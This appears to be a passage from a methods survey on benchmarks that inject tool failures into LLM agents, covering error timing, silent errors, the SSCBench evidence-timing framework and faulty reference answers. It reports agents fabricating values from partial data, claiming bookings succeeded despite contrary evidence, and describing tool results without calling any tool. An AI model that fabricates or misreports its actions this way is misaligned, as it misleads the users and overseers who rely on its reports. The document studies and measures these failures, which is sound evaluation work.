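The alternative tool has to be a real substitute. Chen and colleagues added five alternatives to the 16 tools of a simulated shop, including one that finds products by name instead of by number. Another returns only summaries of a customer's orders. In one run, an agent that switched to this tool had to use two more tools to get the missing details before completing an exchange.

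They tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, and scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points, though they caution that several of the smallest drops could be noise. These scores come only from tasks that an agent could still complete. The existing scoring code gives no credit for stopping on an impossible task, so they used the third scenario only for training. Testing whether agents stop when a task is impossible would require a new scoring rule.

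The failure rate strongly affects scores. Without injected failures, Qwen3-4B, the model that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, passed about 64% of held-out tasks. It passed 53.2% when each call had a 95% chance of running normally, 49.0% at 90%, 35.3% at 80% and 21.6% at 60%. At 60%, a run of ten calls has only a 0.6% chance of avoiding every failure, and Chen and colleagues call this setting a severe stress test, not an estimate of real failure rates. A benchmark that publishes scores at several failure rates gives readers a better idea of what to expect from their own tools.

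If a builder doesn't decide which errors are recoverable, the scoring rule may reward the wrong action. In AgentRobustBench, an agent told that its credentials are "invalid or expired" earns full credit for making the correct call again and none for giving up. Woo and colleagues, by contrast, treat a refused permission as unrecoverable and count stopping as correct.

Whether an agent can recover from an error also depends on what the test environment allows it to do. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. Under that restriction, DeepSeek-V4 completed 9.7% of the tasks with a permission error. When they allowed it to repair the permissions, it completed 81.9%. Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 0% to 4.2%.

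### Where in the run the error goes

Comparisons between agents are fairest when the error occurs at the same point for each. Zhou and colleagues inject every tool failure at the agent's first call, so differences in timing can't affect the scores, but their results don't show how agents handle a failure late in a task. Kaynar and colleagues specify a tool and part of an argument, and the fault occurs at the first call that matches. The fault can then occur later in a task, but in some runs no call matches and it never occurs.

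*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) examines 184 real failed runs in which people had marked the decisive mistake, which tended to come early. The paper's synthetic data is divided into separate sets, with errors concentrated near the beginning, the middle or the end of the run. This is better than placing errors at random steps and reporting one average, because it shows whether position changes the result.

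Test designers also choose how many steps pass between the error and the agent's chance to notice it. *ParaRecover* (2026), a test of agents that call several tools at once, has an easier level, where the error is recent and has not yet spread, and a harder level, where an early error has affected later rounds or several errors are present together. In the flight example, a wrong date is easy to correct right after the booking, but much harder once the agent has also reserved a hotel and a car for the wrong day.

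### How the agent learns of the failure

The position of a failure message in the conversation can change what an agent does. Woo and colleagues tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They fixed their analysis plans before collecting data and switched off random variation in the models' output. The correct action was to repeat the call after a temporary error, change the argument after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable one.

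In the main comparison, each model received the same failures in five forms. The last three forms included a note, worded identically in each, that gave the failed call, the error and a sentence of advice, for example that the failure was temporary and a retry should succeed.

| Form | Where the agent reads about the failure | Is the failed call still in the history? |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | In the tool's response | Yes |
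| C1 | In the tool's response, followed by the advice | Yes |
| C2 | In a note, normally added to the user's earlier message | No |
| C3 | In a note that forms a new user message | Yes |
| C4 | In a note that forms a new user message | No |

A first study tested six models with temporary errors in the ordinary form, as part of the tool's response. Five of the models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. When the team moved the error into a note and removed the failed call, the same five almost always acted correctly.

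That change harmed other models. Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors in form C0, but after only 2% in C2. In C3, which has the same wording as C2, it stopped every time. On average, the smaller models took the correct action 3.9 percentage points more often with C3 than with C2, and the larger models did so 5.3 points more often. Without two Llama models, the difference disappeared, so no form is best for every agent.

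The advice names the right action, so scores in C1 to C4 measure whether a model follows advice rather than whether it can diagnose the problem. Only comparisons among C2, C3 and C4 isolate the effect of how the advice is delivered. Retrying is also safer with the read-only tools in these experiments than with `book_flight`, where a second call might book a second seat.

The effect on whole tasks was mixed. Woo and colleagues built C3 into the software that runs the models and tested it on ToolMaze, a benchmark with injected tool failures. Success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. On Kraishan's tasks, the changes were −1.1 and +0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The team suggests that correcting one step may not be enough to change the final state of a long task.

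How an error reaches the agent is therefore part of the test item. Two agents that run in different software may receive the same failure in different forms, and their scores will reflect that difference. The test builder should either use one form throughout or test each agent with the form it will receive in deployment.

### When nothing looks wrong

An agent can detect a silent error only from the data. Kaynar and colleagues isolated the effect of the data by interrupting the same tool call in each task and changing only the response. They ran four agents three times on each of 27 tasks, for a total of 324 runs for each kind of response. They counted an answer as fabricated if the agent asserted something wrong or unsupported, and as an honest failure if it reported that the information was unavailable or gave no result.

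| Response | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, misleading data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Data unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The share of honest failures hardly changed. Partial data mostly turned answers that would have been correct into fabrications. In another run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The size of the effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated 25% of answers with partial data and none when the data were unavailable, while Llama 3.1 8B fabricated 37% and 33%.

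The agents seldom checked partial or corrupted data. In 554 of 609 runs with such data, they repeated the affected call no more than once. Telling the agents never to invent values lowered the fabrication rate across all fault types from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it didn't help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent has to notice that its data are incomplete before it can follow such an instruction.

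Bench2Robust seems to show the opposite. Qwen3-4B passed 21 to 34% of tasks with silent errors but only 6 to 15% of those with explicit ones. This is probably because a call with a silent error still runs, whereas an explicit failure leaves the work undone, and the model often gave up at that point. If the airline tool books the right flight but reports the wrong departure time, a test that checks only for the booking will pass the agent, even if the agent then tells Ana Ruiz to arrive ten hours late. A silent error should therefore change something that the task depends on, and the scoring rule has to check the part of the result that the error would affect.

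### Planted and natural mistakes

An altered call, like a frozen item, may contain a mistake that the agent would never have made. Agents tend to make mistakes where they misunderstand something, but a generator may put one at a step that the agent understands well. The agent may then spot the planted mistake easily and still miss the ones it makes itself. Planting a mistake need not cause this problem, because a language model works only from text. If the altered call and everything before it matched what the agent would have written, the planted mistake would be identical to a natural one.

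However, planted errors are not always easy to spot. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models correct an error when it comes from someone else but often miss the identical error in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) found that this shortfall averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and that adding the word "Wait" removed most of it. *Self-Correction Bench* found the same weakness when the models had made the errors themselves. This result supports placing altered calls in the agent's own history, although much of the evidence comes from mathematics rather than tool use.

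Planted errors may closely resemble natural ones and still not work as intended. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a program that wrote errors into multiplication problems for training. Given 10,000 attempts at each of 100 natural errors, the program reproduced nearly all of them exactly, but the training still failed to teach the models to correct themselves. This result is about training, but it suggests that looking natural is not a sufficient test of planted errors.

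The main reason to plant errors is that natural ones are scarce and expensive to label. According to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, its 184 real examples come from the only academic dataset in which people marked the step where each run went wrong. Natural errors also differ between models, as the ToolScan scores show. If each agent had to correct its own mistakes, the agents would be tested on different items, and the best agent might have only the hardest mistakes left. If they all had to correct one model's mistakes, the other agents would be correcting mistakes that weren't their own. ParaRecover includes both real failed runs and planted errors, so the two can at least be compared.

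*DataTrace* (2026) compares injected and real faults in data systems, where an agent has to find the cause. Three models found it in 43%, 19% and 11% of cases with injected faults, and in 70%, 45% and 10% of cases based on real incidents. The models ranked in the same order on both, but three models would do so by chance one time in six, and there were only ten real incidents. The types of fault didn't overlap. Nearly all the real faults were silent errors in logic, while the injected ones included structural faults and explicit messages. Injected faults may therefore rank models correctly but give a poor estimate of how often the models succeed on real ones.

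A similar experiment could settle the question for agents' own mistakes. The builder would run several agents on the same tasks and have people mark the first harmful call in each failed run. Each agent would then continue from histories containing its own mistake, another model's mistake, or a planted mistake of the same category, on the same tool and at a similar point. The builder would also include error-free histories to measure false alarms, and keep the agent's written reasoning in some histories but not others. Detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in correction rates near 50% would take roughly 400 mistakes of each kind.

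If correction rates were similar for all three kinds, planted errors would be an adequate substitute. If the rates differed but the agents kept the same order, planted errors could be used to rank agents but not to predict how often they recover in use. If the order changed, scores on planted errors couldn't be used to tell which agent is better at correcting its own mistakes. The test should include at least five agents, since two random orderings of five agents would match only once in 120 times.

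## Deciding what an agent's response to an injected error shows

Suppose an airline tool reports that it has changed a customer's flight when it hasn't, and the agent then tells the customer that the new flight is booked. How to judge the agent depends on whether it could have known that the report was false. If it had already seen that the booking was unchanged, it ignored the evidence. If it could have checked the booking but didn't, it trusted a tool that is normally reliable. If no tool would have revealed the truth, the test was unfair. These three cases can't be distinguished by counting how often the agent repeats false statements.

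SSCBench, which He and colleagues published in October 2026, separates them by recording when contrary evidence reached the agent.

### Evidence, use and adoption

He et al. define an injected fault as a change to one tool interaction that makes the tool return a false claim about a particular fact, while the authoritative records support a different claim. An observation is valid counterevidence to the false claim only if it meets five conditions.

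| Condition | What it requires | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative as the faulty response | The stored reservation qualifies |
| Entity | It concerns the same thing | Another passenger's reservation doesn't count |
| Scope | It concerns the state or request that the false assertion is about | A lookup from before the attempted change doesn't count |
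| Independence | The injection did not alter it to agree with the false assertion | The lookup must return what is really stored |
| Sufficiency | With what the agent already knows about the task and tools, it contradicts the assertion | The old flight is still in the reservation |

An agent uses the fact whenever the content of its message, tool call or handover depends on it. Correct and hedged uses count too, but a lookup counts only if its arguments depend on the fact. The agent adopts the fault if it treats the false value as true in at least one use. Repeating a value only to check it does not count as adoption.

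These definitions give four times. *T_F* is when the faulty response arrives, and *T_E* is when the agent has received all the counterevidence it needs. *T_S* is when the agent first uses the fact after the fault, and *T_U* is when it first uses the false value as true. In a run where the agent adopts the fault, *T_F* < *T_S* ≤ *T_U*. *T_E* can fall at any point, even before *T_F*, and is infinite if the agent never receives all the counterevidence it needs.

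In the flight example, two agents make the same false claim:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests the change and receives "success" (*T_F*) | Requests the change and receives "success" (*T_F*) |
| 2 | Tells the customer that the flight has changed (*T_S* and *T_U*) | Reads the reservation, which still has the old flight (*T_E*) |
| 3 | Reads the reservation, which still has the old flight (*T_E*) | Tells the customer that the flight has changed (*T_S* and *T_U*) |

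Agent A spoke before checking (*T_S* < *T_E*), while Agent B spoke against evidence it had already received (*T_E* < *T_S*). He and colleagues classify runs by *T_S* instead of *T_U* so that they can compare agents that adopt the fault with agents that never do, since both have a first use.

The two agents need different remedies. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) drew a similar distinction for agents that search for passages and then choose which to read. Of 3,807 wrong answers, only 11 to 13% involved both too little reading and an error made after reading relevant evidence. Forcing agents to read before answering raised accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points on questions they would otherwise have answered without reading anything. Forced reading might help Agent A, but Agent B had already read the reservation.

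### Admitting only fair cases

He and colleagues admit a case only if an agent could have seen the contradiction in time. At least one legal continuation from the faulty response must satisfy *T_E* < *T_S* < ∞. The continuation may use only the normal tools and permissions, with arguments that the agent could have obtained from the conversation. The team saves this continuation as a witness. A clean run can't be the witness, because it doesn't contain the fault. If the team finds no witness, it excludes the case, even though a witness may exist.

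Information related to an injected error is not always enough to refute it. In one injected error, a shop tool reports the wrong option for an ordered item, such as a different size. The product record lists every valid option, so it refutes the error only once the agent knows which option belongs to that order. A test builder who counted every product lookup as counterevidence would blame agents for missing a contradiction they could not see.

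The independence condition matters most when a language model simulates the tool. SSCBench runs on ordinary code, so rereading the reservation reliably returns the old flight. If a language model repeats the false confirmation instead, the case has no witness. A builder should therefore run the witness several times on the actual simulator.

Admission alone does not explain what went wrong in a run. In *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026) also required every model-generated case to include a way to verify the misleading claim. Agents followed the claim in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, so they often failed when they could have checked. However, this total does not separate agents that never checked from any that checked and ignored the result.

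### Solving the clean task first

He and colleagues gave an agent a task with an injected error only after it had solved the same task without the error. Otherwise, an agent that can't change flights at all would look like one that can't handle a false confirmation.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of this effect. In its main fault, the service carries out the request but the confirmation gets lost. Over 2,880 pairs of runs, agents completed 83.5% of the clean tasks and 39.0% of the faulted ones. Among pairs whose clean run succeeded, they completed 46.7% of the faulted tasks. On one storage task, all 240 clean runs failed, so no recovery rate can be calculated for it.

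However, a single success without injected errors is weak evidence that an agent can do a task. In Kraishan's experiments, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout matched a fault-free run 59.6% of the time. The difference of about four percentage points is within ordinary variation, but it would look like a 40-point drop if fault-free runs were assumed to always agree. Several fault-free runs per task give a better baseline, and the builder can then require success in most of them.

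The scoring rule can also pass an agent that did nothing. SSCBench uses tasks from τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers and the score depends mainly on the final database. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives the retail figure as 5 of 115 tasks. A do-nothing agent should fail cases with a suppressed update, since the clean task requires a change to the database. For faults in data that the agent only reads, a builder should run a do-nothing agent first and drop any task it passes.

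The tool also has to work when no error is injected. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that MedAgentBench's record tool reports success without ever writing anything. Injecting an error that suppresses an update would therefore change nothing.

Finally, the requirement gives each agent a different set of cases. In SSCBench, agents qualified for only 18 to 22 of the 30 cases with a wrong item option, compared with at least 26 of 30 for every other fault. When He and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the cases that all agents had solved, the differences in when evidence arrived remained. Other builders should publish the same comparison, because a weak agent may qualify for only the easiest cases.

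### What the agents did

SSCBench has 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults. The team fixed the order of the candidate cases in advance and screened them without using any agent's results. Five agent configurations produced 1,191 faulted runs, and the fault took effect in all but two. Three configurations ran each case three times, but the main results use only the first run.

| Fault | Where the contradiction is | Runs with evidence before first use | Runs that adopted the fault |
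|---|---|---|---|
| Return flight moved to an earlier date | In the same response, where the outbound flight is now later than the return | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 |
| Wrong type of payment | In the same response, in the payment identifier | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| Wrong option for an ordered item | In the product record, once the agent links it to the order | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58 |
| Suppressed flight update | In the reservation, if the agent reads it again | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

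The adoption figure for item options leaves out some control cases.

The changed return date is the clearest example of agents overlooking evidence, since every agent accepted a return flight that left before the outbound one. But *T_E* only marks when the evidence became visible, and an agent may never have compared the two dates. A fault that every agent accepts also doesn't show any difference between agents.

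The suppressed update is more informative, because the agent has to fetch the evidence itself.

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the fact | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |

The overall adoption rate is 72%, but only 17 of the 101 runs in which the agent adopted the error support the claim that agents disregard contrary evidence. In the other 84, the agent spoke or acted before seeing any such evidence. An agent that hadn't checked could still have avoided adopting the error by saying only that the system had reported success, but none did.

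Even the 30% is an average over very different agents. GPT-5.6-luna reread the reservation before using the fact in all 29 of its runs and made the false claim in one. DeepSeek-flash had the evidence first in 25 of 30 runs, and the published counts imply that it adopted the fault in at least 13 of those. DeepSeek-v4-pro never reread the reservation and adopted the fault in all 30 runs, so these runs can't show how it would have responded to the evidence. GPT-5.6-terra also adopted the fault every time but usually checked afterwards, a difference hidden by the overall adoption rate, which is 100% for both agents.

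An agent's behaviour could also vary between repeats of the same case. Among the three configurations with repeated runs, 11 of 89 agent-case pairs changed category, for example from seeing the evidence in time to seeing it too late.

### How much the test encourages checking

These results don't prove that seeing the evidence prevented adoption, because agents that reread the reservation may be more careful in other ways. Two paired experiments by He and colleagues come closer to a causal test. When the researchers altered the authoritative record to agree with the false assertion, adoption rose from 47 of 56 runs to all 56 for the suppressed update, and from 22 of 25 to all 25 for the wrong item option.

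In the other experiment, removing a cue to reread the reservation cut the number of runs in which agents reread it from 61 to 18 out of 115. The number of runs in which the evidence arrived before first use fell from 54 to zero, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. The models and the fault stayed the same, so a small feature of the interface largely determined whether the agents appeared careful.

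A frozen item's history can contain a similar cue. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools whose interfaces had changed without warning since an earlier task. In one example, a calendar tool had renamed its `attendees` field to `guests`. An agent that copied its earlier call received a normal confirmation, but the stored event had no participants. Agents with outdated experience failed on most tasks. When the researchers wrote the earlier task by hand and included one checking step, most of the harm disappeared, because the agents copied the check along with the call. A builder who writes careful histories may therefore overestimate how often agents check their work.

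Xu and colleagues tried simple remedies and found that telling the agent about the change barely helped. Checking the result after a write worked, but took more than twice as many model calls. It is reasonable to expect an agent to reread a flight booking before confirming it to a customer, but less so to expect a check after every trivial write. A builder who expects agents to check should decide in advance which actions require it and allow enough steps for it.

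### When the agent already knew the answer

In SSCBench, counterevidence has to come from the task's own records, not from what the model remembers from training. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) instead used what the model remembers as the standard. They asked 14 models each question three times without tools, and counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right at least twice. They then corrupted the tool's output and measured how often the model adopted the false content.

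| Tool | Adoption on all items | Adoption on items the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| A second model that summarises documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor for arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Adopting the tool's answer can be the right choice in web search. For example, an agent that remembers who held an office last year should usually defer to a search result about this year. The arithmetic results are easier to interpret because the correct answer can't have changed. GPT models solved 85 to 94% of the arithmetic problems on their own, but adopted the false result on 49 to 60% of the ones they could solve.

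### Preventing, withdrawing and repairing an error

An agent that makes a false claim may correct itself later. When the injected error was a suppressed update, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence only after making the false claim no longer endorsed it by the end. Of the 17 that made the claim despite having already seen the evidence, 14 still endorsed it. When the error was a wrong item option, 20 of the 32 agents that saw the evidence late still endorsed the error at the end. A score based only on the final message would rate many agents that saw the evidence late above those that saw it beforehand, although both groups misinformed the customer.

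Withdrawing a claim doesn't undo its effects. If the agent has already booked a hotel for the new travel date, apologizing doesn't cancel the booking. He and colleagues recommend reporting prevention and later revision separately, and claiming repair only with evidence from the stored data. Noticing an error is also different from recovering from it. In Kraishan's trials, agents recovered in 55.6% of cases when they treated the faulty result as a problem and in 55.7% when they didn't. The similar rates partly reflect the mix of faults. Within each type of fault, agents that noticed the problem recovered somewhat more often, but the link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

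### Whether people and models can label the runs

People can apply these definitions consistently. Three reviewers independently labelled 120 faulted runs without knowing which agent produced them, and a fourth settled disagreements. The three reviewers' agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for adoption and 0.985 for when the evidence arrived. All three located a first use in 115 runs, and they chose the same step in 114 of them.

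The published results rely on automatic labels, which matched the reviewers' final decisions on adoption in 111 of 120 runs and on timing in 66 of 70. The labels are accurate enough to show the overall pattern, but a few wrong ones could noticeably change a group as small as the 17 runs in which the agent adopted the fault despite early evidence.

General-purpose methods did worse. The table gives F1, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of adopting runs that the method found. The last column counts false alarms, excluding runs where the method gave no verdict.

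| Method | F1 for adoption | Found the exact step of first adoption | False alarms in faulted runs without adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model with the transcript, tool documentation and policy | 0.64 | 34% | 15 of 22 |
| The same, plus a description of the fault and its counterevidence | 0.82 | 49% | 16 of 20 |
| AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing failed runs, adapted to use that description | 0.82 | 51% | 16 of 30 |
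| Rules derived from clean database states | 0.77 | 0% | 29 of 32 |

An F1 of 0.82 is slightly below the score of about 0.85 that a judge would get by always answering "adopted", since 88 of the 120 runs had adopted the fault. The false alarms may explain why the real judges did no better. The judges often detected that something was wrong in the run and blamed the agent, even when it had handled the fault correctly.

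The errors also depend on when, or whether, contradicting evidence appears. The adapted AgentRx found 93% of adopting runs where the evidence came early and 90% where it came late, but only 9% where it never came, leaving nothing in the transcript to contradict the agent's claim. With the suppressed update, such runs make up more than half of all adoptions, so this judge would have missed most of them.

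Narrower questions produce more reliable labels. Kaynar and colleagues found that two judge models agreed 67% of the time when sorting runs into behaviours such as retry loops and fabrication, but 94% of the time when comparing final answers with the known truth. Kraishan had to drop a separate category for agents that noticed a problem and explained it away, because the judge model and a human coder agreed too little on it. A builder can take the timing of the fault from the injection log, use code to find the messages and calls that mention the affected fact, and ask a model only whether each one treats the false value as true. People should then check a sample from each timing group, including runs where the evidence never arrived.

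### What to record and report

For each item, the builder should record the false assertion, the true value, the observations that would refute the assertion, and the saved witness. The builder should also record where the error was injected, whether it persists when the agent repeats the call, and any instruction or example that encourages checking. For each run, the builder should record the four times, the agent's final position and the final stored data. Some events will be impossible to locate, and these should be marked "unknown" because marking them "never" would make agents look as if they hadn't checked.

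The published result should include the number of runs left at each stage. For the suppressed update, the five agents and 30 cases give 150 combinations. Agents solved the clean task in 142 of them, and 141 have a faulted run in which the agent used the fact. In 57 of those, the evidence came first. These counts let a reader distinguish the rate at which the false claim spread (101 of 141) from the rate at which agents made it despite having the evidence (17 of 57). If an agent has no runs in which the evidence came first, as with DeepSeek-v4-pro, the second rate should be reported as missing, not as 0% or 100%. How much harm the error caused is a separate question, which can be answered with a paired clean run, as in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*.

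The rates may not apply elsewhere. SSCBench covers two customer-service environments, and its 30 item-option cases come from only 14 tasks. All four faults come from fixed rules. Each changes one field or blocks one update and leaves everything else intact, so the contradicting evidence is easy to specify. An error written by a language model may alter several facts at once, or change neighbouring fields to match the false one. The builder then has to work out the contradicting evidence for each item separately, and some items will probably have none.

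## Checking the reference answers and the scoring rule

A builder should check the reference answers and the scoring rule for faults before running any agent. A wrong reference answer makes an agent fail for doing the right thing, and a loose scoring rule lets an agent pass without doing anything useful.

### How generated items acquire wrong answers

Templates or language models produce most items of this kind, and separate pieces of code often write the request and the reference answer, so the two can disagree. For example, a template might randomly choose five days for a weather forecast request, then draw again for the reference call and get three. Every agent that asks for five days then fails. A generator can also ignore a condition in the request. If the request is to order a product "if it is in stock" and the reference always contains an order, the reference is wrong whenever the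 product is out of stock.

In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) found faults like these in their own benchmark of 690 office tasks, two years after its release. One template always put "more than" in the request, but the code sometimes computed the answer for "less than". Another request was to push a meeting back by two hours, which would have made it end at 18:30. The request also ruled out meetings after 18:00, so an agent that correctly refused was scored as wrong.

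Other items list only one acceptable action when several exist. In 56 WorkBench tasks, the agent had to plot data since a given date. The reference chart ended on 29 November, the last day with data. An agent that ended its chart on 30 November, the current day in the test, drew the same chart but failed because the file name contained the end date. A few tasks were impossible. To find the person with the fewest assigned tasks, an agent had to count everyone's assigned tasks, but the search tool returned at most five results and no tool listed the staff.

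A correct test item can also become faulty at a later step. A model may change the task when it rewrites the request, as with CriticTool's email about a film, or inject an "error" that does no harm, which may explain some of CriticTool's doubtful wrong-tool labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found the second fault in benchmarks for choosing the better of two answers, some of which create the worse answer by injecting a flaw. When the flawed answer is detailed and the correct one is very short, the flawed answer may still be better, even though it is labeled as worse. They also found that later benchmarks copy wrong answers from earlier ones without rechecking them.

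Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and judged 23 (15.3%) to be wrongly scored. In 16 of these, the scoring code rejected a valid solution, and in seven the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The rate varied from none of 24 runs in one benchmark to five of 23 in two others. Because the sample contained only failures, the audit can't show how many passes were undeserved.

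### An audit of one generated task set

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* is the most detailed study of this problem in simulated tool use. Bhaskar Gurram, an independent researcher, first posted it in April 2026 and later revised it. Its 2,300 tasks cover weather, calendars, medical records, shopping and some general knowledge. The tools are Python functions, and most of them always return the same output for the same arguments.

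Each task had two kinds of reference. One was a short text, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai" or "Event deleted", that described the task instead of answering it. In the test sample, these texts contained no values beyond those in the request, so the Mumbai text, for example, could not be used to check whether an agent gave the right temperature.

The other reference was a stored sequence of correct calls. Gurram compared this sequence with the request in the 945 tasks whose answers could be checked, and found a contradiction in 360 (38%). The most common contradictions were a different product (96 tasks), a different number of forecast days (91), a different set of tools (58) and a different appointment date (57). The generators had drawn values a second time, ignored conditions, or stored the same placeholder call for every task.

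### A validator built from the request

Gurram replaced both references with a validator, a program that works out the correct calls from the request itself. It has a separate parser for each of 38 request templates and uses the stored values only where the request doesn't specify something. It then runs the tools to find the correct outputs and applies four checks to the record of the agent's run.

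| Check | What the run must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Tools | The agent made every required call, in the right order where order matters |
| Parameters | The arguments that the tools actually received match the request |
| State | The agent made exactly the changes that the request calls for |
| Answer values | The answer contains every required value, and each value in it comes from a correct tool output, the request or a simple calculation |

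A run is correct only if it passes all four checks, except that the state check doesn't apply to tasks that change nothing. If a user asks about London and the agent looks up Manchester, the run fails the parameter check. If the agent then reports Manchester's temperature, the run also fails the answer value check, even if the answer is fluent and presents the temperature as London's.

The approach depends on being able to recompute what a tool should have returned. Gurram tested this by replaying every successful call to a stateless tool, and the simulator reproduced all 10,396 outputs except for dates that depend on when a forecast runs. The replay doesn't test the parsers, which could still misread a request. Unit tests on 24 hand-made runs partly address that risk. Separately changing each of 20 scoring details, such as how to compare times, moved the average accuracy of 46.8% by at most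 2.7 points and never changed the ranking of the models.

### Annotators who agree and are wrong

Three annotators also labelled 100 of the runs as correct or incorrect. All three agreed on 91, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.877. Many benchmark papers would present this level of agreement as proof of good labels.

The validator could check 85 of these runs and disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18. Gurram's study compared each disputed run with the recomputed tool outputs. The outputs supported the validator in 16 cases. The other two were ambiguous, such as an event titled "All Hands Meeting" instead of "All Hands".

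In eight of the 18 cases, the agent called no tool and described a plausible result. In four, it correctly refused to book an occupied slot or cancel an event that didn't exist. The annotators marked these refusals wrong because the reference text assumed that the action had taken place.

The annotators were careful, but they had the same descriptive references as the model judges, so they could assess whether an answer suited the task but not whether it was true. High agreement shows that people apply the same standard to the same evidence, and if that evidence is misleading, they will make the same mistakes. A builder should give annotators the tool outputs and the stored data, and include some items with deliberately wrong references to see how many they catch.

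The 16-to-0 result warrants some caution because a single adjudicator settled the disputes. But most of the cases described depend on facts that anyone can check in the record, such as whether the agent called a tool.

### How the scorer changes an experiment

Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% under a simple text-matching rule, which passed an answer if it shared certain words with the reference, and 5.6% under the validator on the same 306 runs. The model had executed no tool in 94% of these runs, but its answers mentioned the right city or event. Across seven models, the text rule ranked 9 of the 21 possible pairs in the opposite order from the validator.

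Gurram then measured the harm done by one wrong argument. Each model attempted the same task twice, once normally and once with an injected error. In the second run, the software replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid value before the call ran, for example by changing London to Manchester or moving a date by 180 days. The agent could discover the change only from the tool's response. The experiment produced 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, and three scorers assessed the same pairs.

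| Scorer | Wrong without the error | Wrong with the error | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 (18.4 to 25.5) |
| Majority of three model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 (−0.2 to 5.6) |
| Text-matching rule | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 (−6.0 to −0.4) |

A researcher who relied on the judges would have concluded that the error had little or no effect. The judges marked most answers wrong even without the error, so few could change from right to wrong. Under the text rule, the error appeared to help, because a report on the wrong city can still contain the required words.

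Of the 516 tasks that agents had solved without the error, the validator marked 286 as failures with it. In 157 of the 286, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. The parameter check fails such a run automatically, even if the final answer is right, so the definition of success might account for part of the effect. However, in 135 of these runs the final answer also contained unsupported values. If the other 22 counted as correct, the increase would still be about 20 points.

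Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4o-mini seemed almost unaffected. Their error rates rose by 0.6 and 2.9 points, compared with 25 to 36 for the other five models. Gemini-2.0-Flash rarely called a tool, and GPT-4o-mini mostly wrote calls that the tools rejected, so there was seldom a working call to corrupt. Evaluations should therefore always report a robustness score alongside the share of runs in which the agent executed a valid call.

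These results come from one author, who developed the parsers while inspecting some of the same data. They also rely on one piece of software for running agents, which listed the tools without their parameter names. When Gurram added the names, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy without injected errors rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Each condition ran only once per task, so the estimate includes ordinary variation between runs. The size of the effect may be quite different in other setups.

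The method works only with tools whose outputs can be recomputed, which rules out most live services unless the builder saves the correct outputs at the time of the test. It also needs requests that a parser can read, such as those built from templates, so it doesn't work for free conversation. The first two versions of the study relied on the judges and the text rule, and Gurram withdrew several of their conclusions after rescoring the runs.

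### The arithmetic of label noise

Some simple arithmetic shows how wrong labels distort a score. Let *a* be an agent's true accuracy, and suppose that a share *e* of pass-or-fail verdicts comes out reversed, regardless of the agent. The agent keeps its deserved passes on a share *a*(1 − *e*) of the items and gains undeserved ones on (1 − *a*)*e*, so its observed accuracy is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

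With *e* = 0.10, agents with true accuracies of 90% and 80% appear to score 82% and 74%. A perfect agent would score 90%.

If 10% of the items are instead impossible to pass, no agent gets an undeserved pass. The observed accuracy is *a*(1 − *e*), where *a* is the accuracy on the sound items, so the two agents appear to score 81% and 72%.

| True accuracy | Observed with 10% of verdicts reversed | Failures that are wrong verdicts | Observed with 10% of items impossible | Failures that are impossible items |
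|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 45% | 18% |
| 80% | 74% | 31% | 72% | 36% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% | 81% | 53% |
| 98% | 88% | 84% | 88% | 85% |

In both cases, the better agent stays ahead but by less. With reversed verdicts, the ten-point gap shrinks to eight. If each agent ran on its own sample of items, detecting the smaller gap would take about twice as many items.

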